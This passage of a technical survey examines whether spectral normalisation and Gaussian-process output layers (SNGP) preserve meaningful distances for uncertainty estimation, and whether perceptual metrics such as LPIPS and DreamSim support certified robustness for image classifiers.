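| CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 images | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 network, SVHN images | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 images | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
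| Bacterial DNA | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |
| **Calibration error** | | | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Bacterial DNA | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.019 |

On images, nearly all of the improvement comes from the Gaussian-process output layer. Spectral normalisation alone changes OOD detection by at most 0.002. Adding it to the Gaussian process leaves detection on CIFAR-10 unchanged or slightly worse. The largest gain from adding it is 0.011, for the CIFAR-100 network tested on house numbers, where results varied by about 0.02 between runs. On ImageNet, spectral normalisation alone more than doubled the calibration error, from 0.032 to 0.079, though SNGP had the lowest error of the four models, at 0.013.

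DUQ's gradient penalty did worse in the same comparison. Adding it to the Gaussian-process layer lowered the score for detecting house numbers from 0.964 to 0.939 for the CIFAR-10 network and from 0.835 to 0.777 for the CIFAR-100 network.

On bacterial DNA, spectral normalisation helps at least as much as the output layer does. But this network has no residual blocks, only one convolution, a pooling step that keeps only the largest responses, and two fully connected layers, the last of which SNGP replaces. The theorem about x + g(x) therefore doesn't apply, and the improvement isn't evidence for the residual lower bound. Normalisation also raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.6%, which suggests that it may simply have reduced overfitting.

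The 2020 experiments gave spectral normalisation a larger role. Liu and colleagues measured OOD detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, for which 1 is also perfect. On CIFAR-100, neither change helped by itself, but the two together did:

| CIFAR-100 network, 2020 | Neither | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN images | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.923 |
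| CIFAR-10 images | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.801 |

The 2020 experiments also used a different uncertainty score, which depends on the overall size of the class scores, but this doesn't seem to explain the discrepancy. When Liu and colleagues applied the 2020 score to the 2022 networks, adding normalisation to the Gaussian process raised AUROC by only 0.007 and 0.002 on these two tests. By then they had begun tuning the size of the variance on held-out data, so a better output layer may have left less for normalisation to correct.

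### Surface distance and semantic distance

The theory behind SNGP assumes a metric suited to the data, but spectral normalisation acts on Euclidean distance. Liu and colleagues argued in 2020 that bi-Lipschitz features usually preserve meaningful distances anyway, because they are sensitive to meaningful changes but not to meaningless noise. This argument assumes its conclusion, because bounds on pixel distance apply equally to meaningful and meaningless changes of the same length.

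The closing discussion of the 2022 paper is more careful. Liu and colleagues grant that the method appears to preserve only a surface distance, such as the one between pixels, and they find it surprising that it helps with images and text at all. To relate the two distances, they borrow the idea of metric distortion. For two inputs, let ρ be their semantic distance divided by their surface distance. Where ρ is below 1, meaning changes less than the surface does, as when noise alters many pixels of a photograph. Where ρ is above 1, meaning changes more, as when someone adds the word "not" to a sentence. (Their formal definition calls ρ high in the first case, which is a slip.)

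If features preserve surface distance with constants L₁ and L₂, then substituting semantic distance divided by ρ gives

(L₁/ρ) · semantic distance ≤ feature distance ≤ (L₂/ρ) · semantic distance.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bound on surface distance gives a basic, looser guarantee for semantic distance. The guarantee is weak because ρ, the ratio of semantic to surface distance, can be different for every pair of inputs. In pixel distance, the image of black and white stripes is 32 from its shifted copy but only 16 from a blank grey square. Suppose the semantic distances are 1 and 32, respectively. Then ρ is 1/32 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Features that perfectly preserve pixel distance satisfy the inequality for both pairs, yet they place the blank square closer to the stripes than the shifted copy is.

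Their other argument doesn't depend on pixel distance being meaningful. Training with cross-entropy pushes a network to make its scores ever larger, which it can do by stretching features enormously along the few directions that separate the training classes. Differences in other directions then hardly count, even if they would reveal an unfamiliar object. Limiting the stretch prevents the most extreme distortion, though the network can still discard some information. This is a more plausible account of networks with c = 6 than preserved pixel distances, though the evidence for it is indirect. Liu and colleagues present the whole discussion as a starting point for future work.

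### Data augmentation as a source of meaning

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its images, such as rotated ones, under the original labels. Liu and colleagues argue that this supplies the semantic distance that spectral normalisation lacks. A person who knows the task chooses changes that preserve an image's meaning, and training teaches the network to ignore them. The effect extends only to the neighbourhood of the training images, whereas a Lipschitz bound holds everywhere, but augmentation can distinguish directions in which meaning changes from directions in which it doesn't.

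A strict lower bound would limit what augmentation can do. Sharif and colleagues' slightly rotated dog is at least 15.8 from the original photograph in pixel distance. With ten blocks at α = 0.1, the features of the two pictures would have to stay at least 0.35 × 15.8 = 5.5 apart. Under the kernel above, images that far apart are practically unrelated, so no amount of augmentation could make the rotated dog familiar. The caps used in practice are loose enough for augmentation to work.

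To test the combination, Liu and colleagues retrained their image networks with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image. OOD detection was then:

| Test, with AugMix | Neither | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, SVHN images | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 images | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.927 | 0.925 |
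| CIFAR-100 network, SVHN images | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 images | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.798 |

They predicted that augmentation would improve the network with only a Gaussian-process layer, and it did on three of the four tests. For the CIFAR-10 network detecting CIFAR-100 images, which look much like its training data, AugMix alone raised AUROC by 0.030, the Gaussian process alone by 0.009, and spectral normalisation alone by 0.001.

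Liu and colleagues also report that augmentation narrows the gap between SNGP and the network with only a Gaussian process, which would be expected if both techniques improve distances in the same way, but their figures don't support this claim. The only sizeable gap, for the CIFAR-100 network on house numbers, widened from 0.011 to 0.015. The gaps on the other tests were very small even without augmentation.

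AugMix also made the networks more accurate, especially on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, where the ordinary CIFAR-100 network's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 66.4%. The better OOD detection supports the argument about meaning, but it could also come from better features in general, and the experiment didn't measure distances between features.

Augmentation also depends on knowing which changes are harmless, and these are hard to list for bacterial DNA. An alternative is to pretrain on a large collection of other data. In a test on text, Liu and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort chatbot requests into 150 kinds and detect requests that fit none of them. They normalised only one fully connected layer near the output, because they found BERT's features already preserved distances well.

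AUROC was 0.897 with neither change, 0.922 with spectral normalisation, 0.941 with the Gaussian process and 0.969 with both. Adding normalisation to the Gaussian process thus raised AUROC by 0.028, more than in any of the 2022 tests on images or DNA. It raised the area under the precision–recall curve by 0.049, about as much as on CIFAR-100 in 2020. The normalised layer has no skip connection, so the residual theorem doesn't explain this gain either. But the layer acts on distances between features that BERT learned from a large body of text, and these are probably much closer to semantic distances than pixel distances are.

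## Whether normalised ResNets preserve input distances

Image classifiers usually violate both conditions for SNGP's lower bound on feature distances, because their residual corrections can have Lipschitz constants above 1 and their layers reduce the number of dimensions. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved that reducing the number of dimensions rules out a lower bound for the whole network. They then proposed a different explanation, based on the difference between coarse and fine detail, for why normalised networks seem to detect unfamiliar images well.

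### More pixels than features

They prove that no map from n dimensions to fewer than n is bi-Lipschitz. The simplest case is a map from a plane to a line, which assigns a number to each point of the plane. An upper Lipschitz bound makes this number vary continuously. Suppose two opposite points move round a circle, and consider the first point's number minus the second's. After half a turn the points have swapped places, so the difference has changed sign and must have been zero somewhere on the way. There, two points a full diameter apart have the same number, so the map has no positive lower Lipschitz bound.

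The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this argument to any number of dimensions. Smith and colleagues use a related theorem by Brouwer. They say the result is probably not new to mathematicians, but that researchers studying uncertainty had overlooked it.

The CIFAR-10 network, a Wide ResNet, turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, some image has the same features as its own negative, although the two are at least 1 apart in pixel distance. No cap on the spectral norms can prevent this. Such an image may well look like noise, so the theorem doesn't prove that different photographs end up with the same features.

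The older justification is still in use. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) assumes that spectral normalisation makes a network bi-Lipschitz, and Hofman and colleagues run SNGP with a cap of 6. The regression paper also describes a variant that appends the raw input to the features. That variant does have a lower bi-Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because the appended input alone preserves every distance, though for images these are pixel distances.

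### Dropping every second pixel

Smith and colleagues treat each downsampling layer as a full-size operation followed by decimation, which keeps only every second pixel in each direction. A row of eight pixels shows what this can do:

| Row | Pixels | After decimation | After averaging neighbours, then decimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 | ½ ½ ½ ½ |
| Shifted stripes | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 | ½ ½ ½ ½ |
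| White | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

The stripes and the white row are 2 apart, but decimation makes them identical. This is aliasing, in which a fine pattern turns into a coarser one. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, decimation by two does not alias patterns that take more than four pixels to repeat. Blurring the row first keeps the stripes distinct from white but makes them identical to their shifted copy. It makes the loss more predictable, but the row still shrinks from eight numbers to four.

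This account treats each channel separately, but a network can spread information over several. If one channel contains the row and another contains the row shifted by one pixel, the two decimated channels together still contain all eight values. The Wide ResNet is large enough to do this, since its three stages hold 163,840, 81,920 and 40,960 values, all far more than the 3,072 in the input. Only the final pooling reduces them to 640.

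Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, trained a ResNet to tell 400 wave patterns apart by frequency. The network downsampled twice, and more than half of the frequency components in its downsampled layers were aliased, yet it classified 99.2% of noisy images correctly. Adding channels helped on this task, but adding layers didn't. *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing* (2024) likewise argues that extra channels raise the effective sampling rate. But Ribeiro and Schön's task required distinguishing frequencies, and a network that separates cats from dogs may not need to preserve them.

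### Low frequencies in a residual block

Since low frequencies survive decimation, Smith and colleagues asked whether residual blocks preserve the distance between two images after a low-pass filter has removed their fine detail. Convolutions keep frequencies separate, but ReLU mixes them, so they assume that the difference between the images is mostly low-frequency, meaning that no other frequency band of the same width contains more of it. They argue that ReLU then can't increase the low-frequency distance.

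If this assumption holds, a correction g built from convolutions with norms below 1 changes the low-frequency distance by at most a fraction L < 1, so the block preserves at least a fraction 1 − L of it. The bound extends to the whole network if the assumption also holds for the intermediate feature maps.

An appendix to the paper incorrectly gives 1/(1 + L) as the minimum factor by which a block scales ordinary distances. If g(x) = −Lx, the block multiplies every distance by 1 − L. At L = 0.5, this factor is 0.5, which is below the claimed minimum of 0.67. The paper's proof for low frequencies uses 1 − L, as does *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025).

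The low-frequency theorem has a more serious problem, because ReLU can increase low-frequency distance even when the assumption holds. Take two rows of four values, and let the low-frequency band contain only the mean:

| | First row | Its mean | Second row | Its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7, 7, −2, −2 | 2.5 | 0, 0, −1, −1 | −0.5 |
| After ReLU | 7, 7, 0, 0 | 3.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Input − (6/7) · ReLU | 1, 1, −2, −2 | −0.5 | 0, 0, −1, −1 | −0.5 |

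The difference between the inputs is (7, 7, −1, −1), and its mean is its largest frequency component, so the assumption holds. ReLU widens the gap between the means from 3 to 3.5 because it removes the two −1s that partly offset the 7s. The correction has a Lipschitz constant of 6/7, yet the block's outputs have equal means, so the block preserves none of the low-frequency distance. Smith and colleagues' account can therefore describe what trained networks tend to do, but it is not a guarantee.

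### Checks on trained networks

Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. To match their theory more closely, they blurred before downsampling and moved batch normalisation out of the corrections. The assumption about low frequencies held for 80% of the image differences they tested on MNIST, 86% on FashionMNIST and 66% on CIFAR-10. In some inner layers it held for fewer than 20%.

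They also checked whether each correction shrank low-frequency distances. If it does, the block preserves at least part of those distances. The table gives the share of cases that passed this check in each network's worst block.

| Norm cap | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| 9 | 61% | 85% | 100% |
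| No normalisation | 60% | 86% | 100% |

With caps above 1, violations were common early in training and mostly disappeared later, and Smith and colleagues couldn't explain why. They see the results as strong support for their account. But on CIFAR-10 the network without normalisation passed too, so normalisation can't be the reason it passed. The perfect scores for caps below 1 may also mean little, because the paper describes the test in two ways. In one of them, the correction acts on already filtered images, so any correction with a constant below 1 passes automatically.

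The strict caps didn't improve uncertainty estimates on CIFAR-10 either. Without normalisation, the network detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.897 at a cap of 3 and 0.869 at a cap of 0.9. For house numbers the figures were 0.956, 0.941 and 0.935, though these varied more between runs. A cap of 0.9 also lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.2% to 90.6% on FashionMNIST.

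*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that small Lipschitz constants themselves cause feature collapse, because they concentrate the outputs around their mean. This concentration is mostly a change of scale. For example, halving every feature halves the spread but doesn't merge any distinct points, and an output layer can adjust to the new scale.

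In ordinary SNGP networks, batch normalisation can loosen the constraint considerably. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) reports that batch-normalisation layers in trained ResNets have Lipschitz constants of up to about 12.

### Constructing pairs that collapse

Collapsed pairs are easy to construct by changing an image in small steps that barely affect its features. With 3,072 inputs and 640 features, each image has at least 2,432 independent directions for such steps. A step of length ε in one of these directions changes the features by an amount proportional to ε². Covering a fixed distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, so the total change in the features is proportional to ε and can be made as small as desired.

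Finding these directions exactly is slow for large networks. Smith and colleagues instead took random steps and removed from each the part that would move the features farthest from their starting point. On CIFAR-10, they moved images a distance of about 4.47 and measured how far the features moved:

| Norm cap | Any change | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
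| 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Strict normalisation made it somewhat harder to keep the features fixed, though the networks' features may differ in overall scale. The results in the low-frequency column contradict the simple version of the account, because low-frequency changes should have been the hardest to hide but were the easiest. Smith and colleagues attribute this to inner layers, where the difference between two images need not stay mostly low-frequency.

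To test this, they put a low-pass filter after every residual block. The search then no longer found low-frequency changes that left the features nearly unchanged. However, the filters greatly reduced accuracy, so the classifier evidently relies on fine detail.

### Low-frequency distance and meaning

Preserving low-frequency distances, even perfectly, is useful only if they reflect differences in meaning better than pixel distances do. They do for small shifts. Two downsampling stages safely preserve only patterns that take at least eight pixels to repeat. After low-pass filtering to keep only those patterns, moving a thin line one pixel sideways changes the image less than half as much as erasing it, compared with 1.4 times as much before filtering.

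Low-frequency distance is worse than pixel distance for changes in brightness. A uniform change in brightness has frequency zero, so filtering leaves all of it. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so filtering leaves only about a sixteenth of its squared distance, or a quarter of its distance. Wang and Bovik's brightened and grainy copies are equally far from the original in pixel distance. In low-frequency distance, the brightened copy would be about four times as far away as the grainy one, although it looks much better.

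Filtering also shrinks the distance produced by erasing a thin stroke. Brightening a 32 × 32 digit by 0.1 and erasing a straight ten-pixel stroke each move it about 3.2 in pixel distance. After filtering, the brightened digit is still 3.2 from the original, but the digit without its stroke is only about 1.5 away, so a change that can turn a 9 into a 4 is now measured as the smaller of the two.

### Corrupted images and changing weather

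The remaining evidence comes from tests of the uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues measured how well several methods' uncertainty estimates identify mistakes as conditions gradually worsen. They used CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and corrupted street scenes from Cityscapes. In the driving simulator CARLA, they lowered the sun from midday to below the horizon and added rain. For the street scenes, the networks label every pixel. The table gives the AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones.

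| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beats the ordinary network, but SNGP scored slightly lower on CARLA, the most realistic test. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which also uses spectral normalisation, did worse than guessing on CARLA. It judges uncertainty only by how common an image's features are in the training data, but a network can get an unusual image right. SNGP probably did better because it also uses the class scores.

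They then varied the strength of the constraint in small networks trained on MNIST and tested on rotated digits. Stronger bi-Lipschitz constraints did not reliably improve the uncertainty estimates, and those imposed with DUQ's gradient penalty made the estimates worse. Postels and colleagues suspect the cause is Euclidean distance, which they do not consider meaningful for images. The dimension theorem may also explain the result, since these networks reduced 784 pixels to 100 features.

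Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, separated the effect of residual connections from that of spectral normalisation. They attribute most of the protection against feature collapse to the residual connections. Adding normalisation could improve OOD detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it brought no significant gain on CIFAR-100 or medical images and lowered accuracy on shifted data. For example, a network trained on grey digits classifies coloured ones less accurately if it must preserve differences in colour, which have no bearing on the label.

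*ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that is favourable but indirect. An AI coding agent repeatedly edited an SNGP program for CIFAR-100. When the agent also saw measurements of how unevenly the features distorted distances, the resulting networks detected house numbers better in all three rounds, though only barely in one. The agent received information about class margins along with these measurements, and its edits changed several parts of the network, so the gain may not come from preserving distances better.

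### Distance preservation or ordinary regularisation

Spectral normalisation might improve uncertainty estimates simply by reducing overfitting, as other regularisers do. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested this on tabular data in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real data sets, including measurements of wine and abalone, and generated new target values from random functions with known noise. This let them calculate how uncertain a prediction should be at each point and compare that with a network's estimate.

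They tuned eight methods under three conditions: no extra constraint, spectral normalisation with a cap between 0.5 and 3, and strong weight decay, a standard regulariser that penalises large weights. Each comparison covered 195 tasks. To measure distance preservation, they took the closest quarter of 20,000 random input pairs and calculated the rank correlation between input distance and feature distance. The table shows changes relative to the unconstrained networks. Uncertainty quality is the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and the expected error calculated from the known functions.

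| Method | Preservation, with normalisation | Uncertainty quality, with normalisation | Uncertainty quality, with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | +0.172 | +0.103 | +0.049 |
| Function-space Laplace | +0.155 | +0.108 | +0.046 |
| DEUP | +0.345 | +0.108 | +0.020 |
| Evidential | +0.184 | +0.109 | +0.023 |
| SWAG | +0.237 | −0.080 | −0.016 |
| Dropout | +0.244 | −0.006 | −0.020 |
| Ensemble | +0.179 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
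| Bagging | +0.150 | −0.026 | −0.035 |

The first four methods estimate uncertainty from the features of a single network, and all four improved. The last four measure disagreement between several versions of a network, and none improved noticeably, although their features preserved distances better too. Weight decay changed distance preservation by only 0.01 on average.

To separate the explanations, Wizgall and colleagues fitted a regression for each method:

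change in uncertainty quality = β₁ · change in preservation + β₂ · change in prediction error + β₃ · (1 for normalisation, 0 for weight decay) + β₄ · change in depth + a constant for each data set.

Uncertainty quality here is the correlation between a method's uncertainty estimates and the variance of the functions that remain plausible given the data. If normalisation works by preserving distances, β₁ should be positive and β₃ close to zero. For the two Laplace methods, which estimate how precisely the data determine the last layer's weights, β₁ was 0.40 and 0.51 standard deviations. β₃ was 0.00 and −0.08, neither clearly different from zero. Among the normalised networks alone, those whose distance preservation rose more also improved more in uncertainty quality. DEUP and the evidential method showed no such relation, so something else must explain their gains.

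This is the best evidence that distance preservation can help, but it isn't conclusive, because normalisation also cut prediction error to 57% of its original level on average, compared with 83% for weight decay. The regression adjusts for this, but the researchers didn't vary preservation independently of everything else. The result also may not carry over to images. The inputs were short lists of standardised measurements, for which Euclidean distance is a more reasonable choice than it is for images, and the networks had at most four residual blocks and no image downsampling.

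Even on tabular data, distance from the training data doesn't capture every difference between inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained a version of SNGP on white wines and tested whether it was more uncertain about red ones. Its AUROC was 0.976, but using only each wine's distance from the training data gave 0.982. When they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, SNGP fell to 0.547, close to guessing, while an ensemble reached 0.666. A classifier trained to tell these wines apart scored 0.954, so they still differed clearly, mainly in their combinations of acidity and sulphur dioxide. With only 134 wines of each colour, this is more an illustration than a general result.

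## Robustness measured by learned perceptual distances: LPIPS and LipSim

If pixel distance is a poor measure of how much images differ, the most direct alternative is to compare the internal features that a trained network computes for each image. A network that recognises objects has to respond to edges, textures and shapes, so distances between its features may match semantic differences better than pixel distances do. Lipschitz certificates also work with such a distance, but unless the feature network is constrained as well, tiny pixel changes can make its features misleading.

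### How LPIPS compares two images

The best-known distance of this kind is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced together with their forced-choice data. It runs both images through an image classifier, often AlexNet, and takes the outputs of several layers. At each position in a layer, the channels form a list of numbers, and LPIPS rescales this list to length 1. It then multiplies each channel by a weight, takes the squared Euclidean distance between the two images' lists, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

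LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₚ(x) − ŷₗₚ(x′))‖².

Here ŷₗₚ(x) is the rescaled list at position p of layer l, HₗWₗ is the number of positions in the layer, wₗ contains the weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

For example, suppose LPIPS uses one layer with one position, two channels and weights of 1. If the first image produces (3, 4) and the second (4, 3), rescaling to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the LPIPS value is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

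Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human choices and left the network unchanged. For VGG, another image classifier, they learned only 1,472 weights. Most of the benefit comes from the network's original training. With all weights equal to 1, AlexNet's features agreed with people 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance. Randomly initialized networks hardly improved on pixel distance. Retraining the whole network on human choices improved agreement with people on the kinds of distortion in the training data but reduced it on the output of real image-processing software.

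The unweighted form is the square of an ordinary Euclidean distance. If φ(x) is one long vector containing all the rescaled lists, each divided by √(HₗWₗ), then

LPIPS(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖².

The learned weights make little difference, because one can multiply them into φ. A classifier that takes φ(x) as its input can have a certificate in feature space. If its scores have Lipschitz constant L as a function of φ(x), and the margin is M, the prediction can't change while ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ is below M / (L√2). The derivation is the same as for pixels, and it holds for any function φ.

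### When a feature distance is a metric

LPIPS as Zhang and colleagues defined it is not a metric, because it uses squared distances, which can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose three images have the rescaled features (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The squared distance from the second to each of the others is 0.59, for a total of 1.17, which is less than the squared distance of 2 between the first and third. Taking the square root restores the inequality, since 0.77 + 0.77 is more than 1.41. Some papers take the root and others, such as *E-LPIPS* (2019), keep the square. An LPIPS value of 0.5 with the root is 0.25 without it, so thresholds from different papers aren't always comparable.

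Many newer distances use 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. For vectors of length 1, this is half the squared Euclidean distance, so it also violates the triangle inequality. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that taking the square root restores the inequality here too. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier certification method that needs the triangle inequality. To apply it to perceptual distances, its inventors had to substitute a weaker inequality, which made the guarantee very loose.

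Even with the square root, different images can be at distance zero, so the result is a pseudometric. In the example with two channels, features of (3, 4) and (6, 8) both rescale to (0.6, 0.8). The main term of JLD, a feature distance that Saini and colleagues proposed in 2026, reduces each patch of 14 × 14 colour pixels, which has 588 values, to 64 numbers. At any image, at least 89% of the independent directions in which the pixels can change therefore leave this term the same, to a first approximation. This is a problem only if people notice those changes, because a certificate in this distance would then cover images that look different.

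### DreamSim and the evidence from human judgements

Stephanie Fu and coauthors introduced DreamSim in 2023. It joins the features of three large networks: DINO, which learned from images without labels, and two versions of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine between their joined features. Fu and coauthors then fine-tuned the networks to match human choices on NIGHTS, a data set that *DiffSim* (2024) describes as 20,019 triplets of generated pictures. The pictures in a triplet differ in features such as pose, colour, shape and the number of objects, so NIGHTS is closer to a test of meaning than Zhang and colleagues' small patches.

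DreamSim agrees with people on 96.2% of the NIGHTS test choices. On the patches it agrees 73.1% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. Saini and colleagues compared distances by their rank correlation with human ratings. Averaged over the four databases of mostly simple distortions, the correlation was 0.76 for PSNR, 0.80 for LPIPS and 0.87 for DreamSim. On the database with output from restoration and generative networks, it was 0.26, 0.61 and 0.76. So learned distances are better than pixel distance, and the advantage is largest where pixel distance is worst. But LPIPS is sensitive to image size. Enlarging the images in one database from 256 to 512 pixels on the short side lowered its correlation from 0.76 to 0.66.

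A forced choice tests only which of two images is closer, but a certified radius depends on the size of the distance. *UniSlider* (2026) tested size more directly by asking people which of two edits changed a picture more and calculating a scale of perceived change for each of 15 scenes. DreamSim and a newer distance called TPIPS matched this scale best, followed by LPIPS and CLIP. All four tracked the size of the change about as well as they tracked the order.

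No single distance can suit every purpose, however. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. The red square is closer for classifying colours, and the blue circle for classifying shapes. *CLPIPS* (2026) likewise criticises LPIPS for using the same scale whether a person cares about colour, composition, content or style.

### Adversarial training in LPIPS distance

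*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS to defend classifiers against kinds of image change that were absent from training. Ordinary adversarial training searches a small ball in pixel distance around each training image for the most damaging change. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) instead searches a ball in LPIPS distance, computed with the square root and without learned weights. The ball's complicated shape makes the search harder, so PAT maximises the classifier's error minus a penalty for leaving the ball. The LPIPS features can come from a separate AlexNet or from the classifier itself, in which case the distance changes during training.

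Laidlaw and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers against four attacks. The first changes the image by at most 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance, and the second by at most 1 in Euclidean distance. The third slightly bends the image, and the fourth shifts its colours. The final column gives the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under all four attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | Euclidean | Bending | Recolouring | All four |
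|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Against Euclidean changes | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Against the worst of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT, own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

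PAT did as well as training against all four attacks, although it used none of them and took a quarter of the time. It did worse against the pixel-distance attacks than training specialised for them, and the AlexNet version lost a lot of accuracy on unaltered images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with JPEG-like distortion as a fifth attack, PAT with the classifier's own features classified 32.5% of images correctly under every attack, compared with 12.3% for training against Euclidean changes.

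This is probably because LPIPS puts different kinds of change on a similar scale, whereas a pixel ball large enough to include a slightly bent image also includes severe noise. Laidlaw and colleagues repeated Zhang and colleagues' same-or-different test with ImageNet photographs and altered copies of them. The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Because this correlation is between averages for whole attacks, it is weaker evidence that LPIPS matches human judgment on any one image.

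PAT provides no guarantee, and the classifiers it trains aren't very robust even in the distance used to train them. When Laidlaw and colleagues searched for the worst change within an LPIPS distance of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with AlexNet features got only 9.8% of images right, and the one trained with its own features got 2.1%.

### Prototypes with certificates in LPIPS

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, gave the first certificates in LPIPS distance. Their classifier stores learned points in feature space, called prototypes, each with a class label. It gives a new image the label of the closest prototype, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the closest training image.

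Suppose an image's features are at distance a from the closest prototype of the predicted class and at distance b from the closest prototype of any other class. As with the classifier made from distances to two classes, the label can't change within a radius of (b − a)/2, and this holds in any pseudometric.

Euclidean distance allows a larger radius. The boundary between two prototypes is the flat surface halfway between them, and the image's distance from it is (b² − a²)/(2c), where c is the distance between the prototypes. With a = 3, b = 4 and c = 5, the radius rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Voráček and Hein enlarge it further by leaving out feature vectors that no image can produce. LPIPS rescales the list at every position to a fixed length, and AlexNet's features are never negative, so the feature vectors of images all lie in a small, curved part of the feature space. Leaving out the rest raised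 certified robust accuracy considerably.

On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier had 80.3% accuracy and 40.5% certified robust accuracy. Voráček and Hein compare the certified figure with the 9.8% accuracy of PAT's classifier under attack. Under the same attack, the prototype classifier's accuracy was 70.3%, so its true robust accuracy is between 40.5% and 70.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the prototype classifier, because it classifies images with the same AlexNet features that define the distance, whereas PAT trains a separate network.

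But the certificates give little protection against small changes in pixels. Under attack, accuracy fell to 51% at a pixel distance of 0.14, 29% at 0.25, 5% at 0.5 and zero at 1. LipNeXt, by comparison, has a certified robust accuracy of at least 73% at 0.14.

### The circularity of a learned distance

This collapse is consistent with the certificates, and it shows how far tiny pixel changes can move the features. About 40% of the test images were certified at an LPIPS distance of 0.5, but only 5% kept the right label under attack at a pixel distance of 0.5. So the attack moved the features by more than 0.5 for at least 35% of the images. A pixel distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about two brightness levels out of 255.

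Using LPIPS to define robustness is therefore circular. The distance is supposed to determine which changes a classifier should ignore, but it comes from a network with the same weakness as the classifier. Dividing a certified radius in feature space by the feature map's Lipschitz constant gives a radius in pixel distance, as in Khan and colleagues' theorem, but nothing in LPIPS keeps that constant small.

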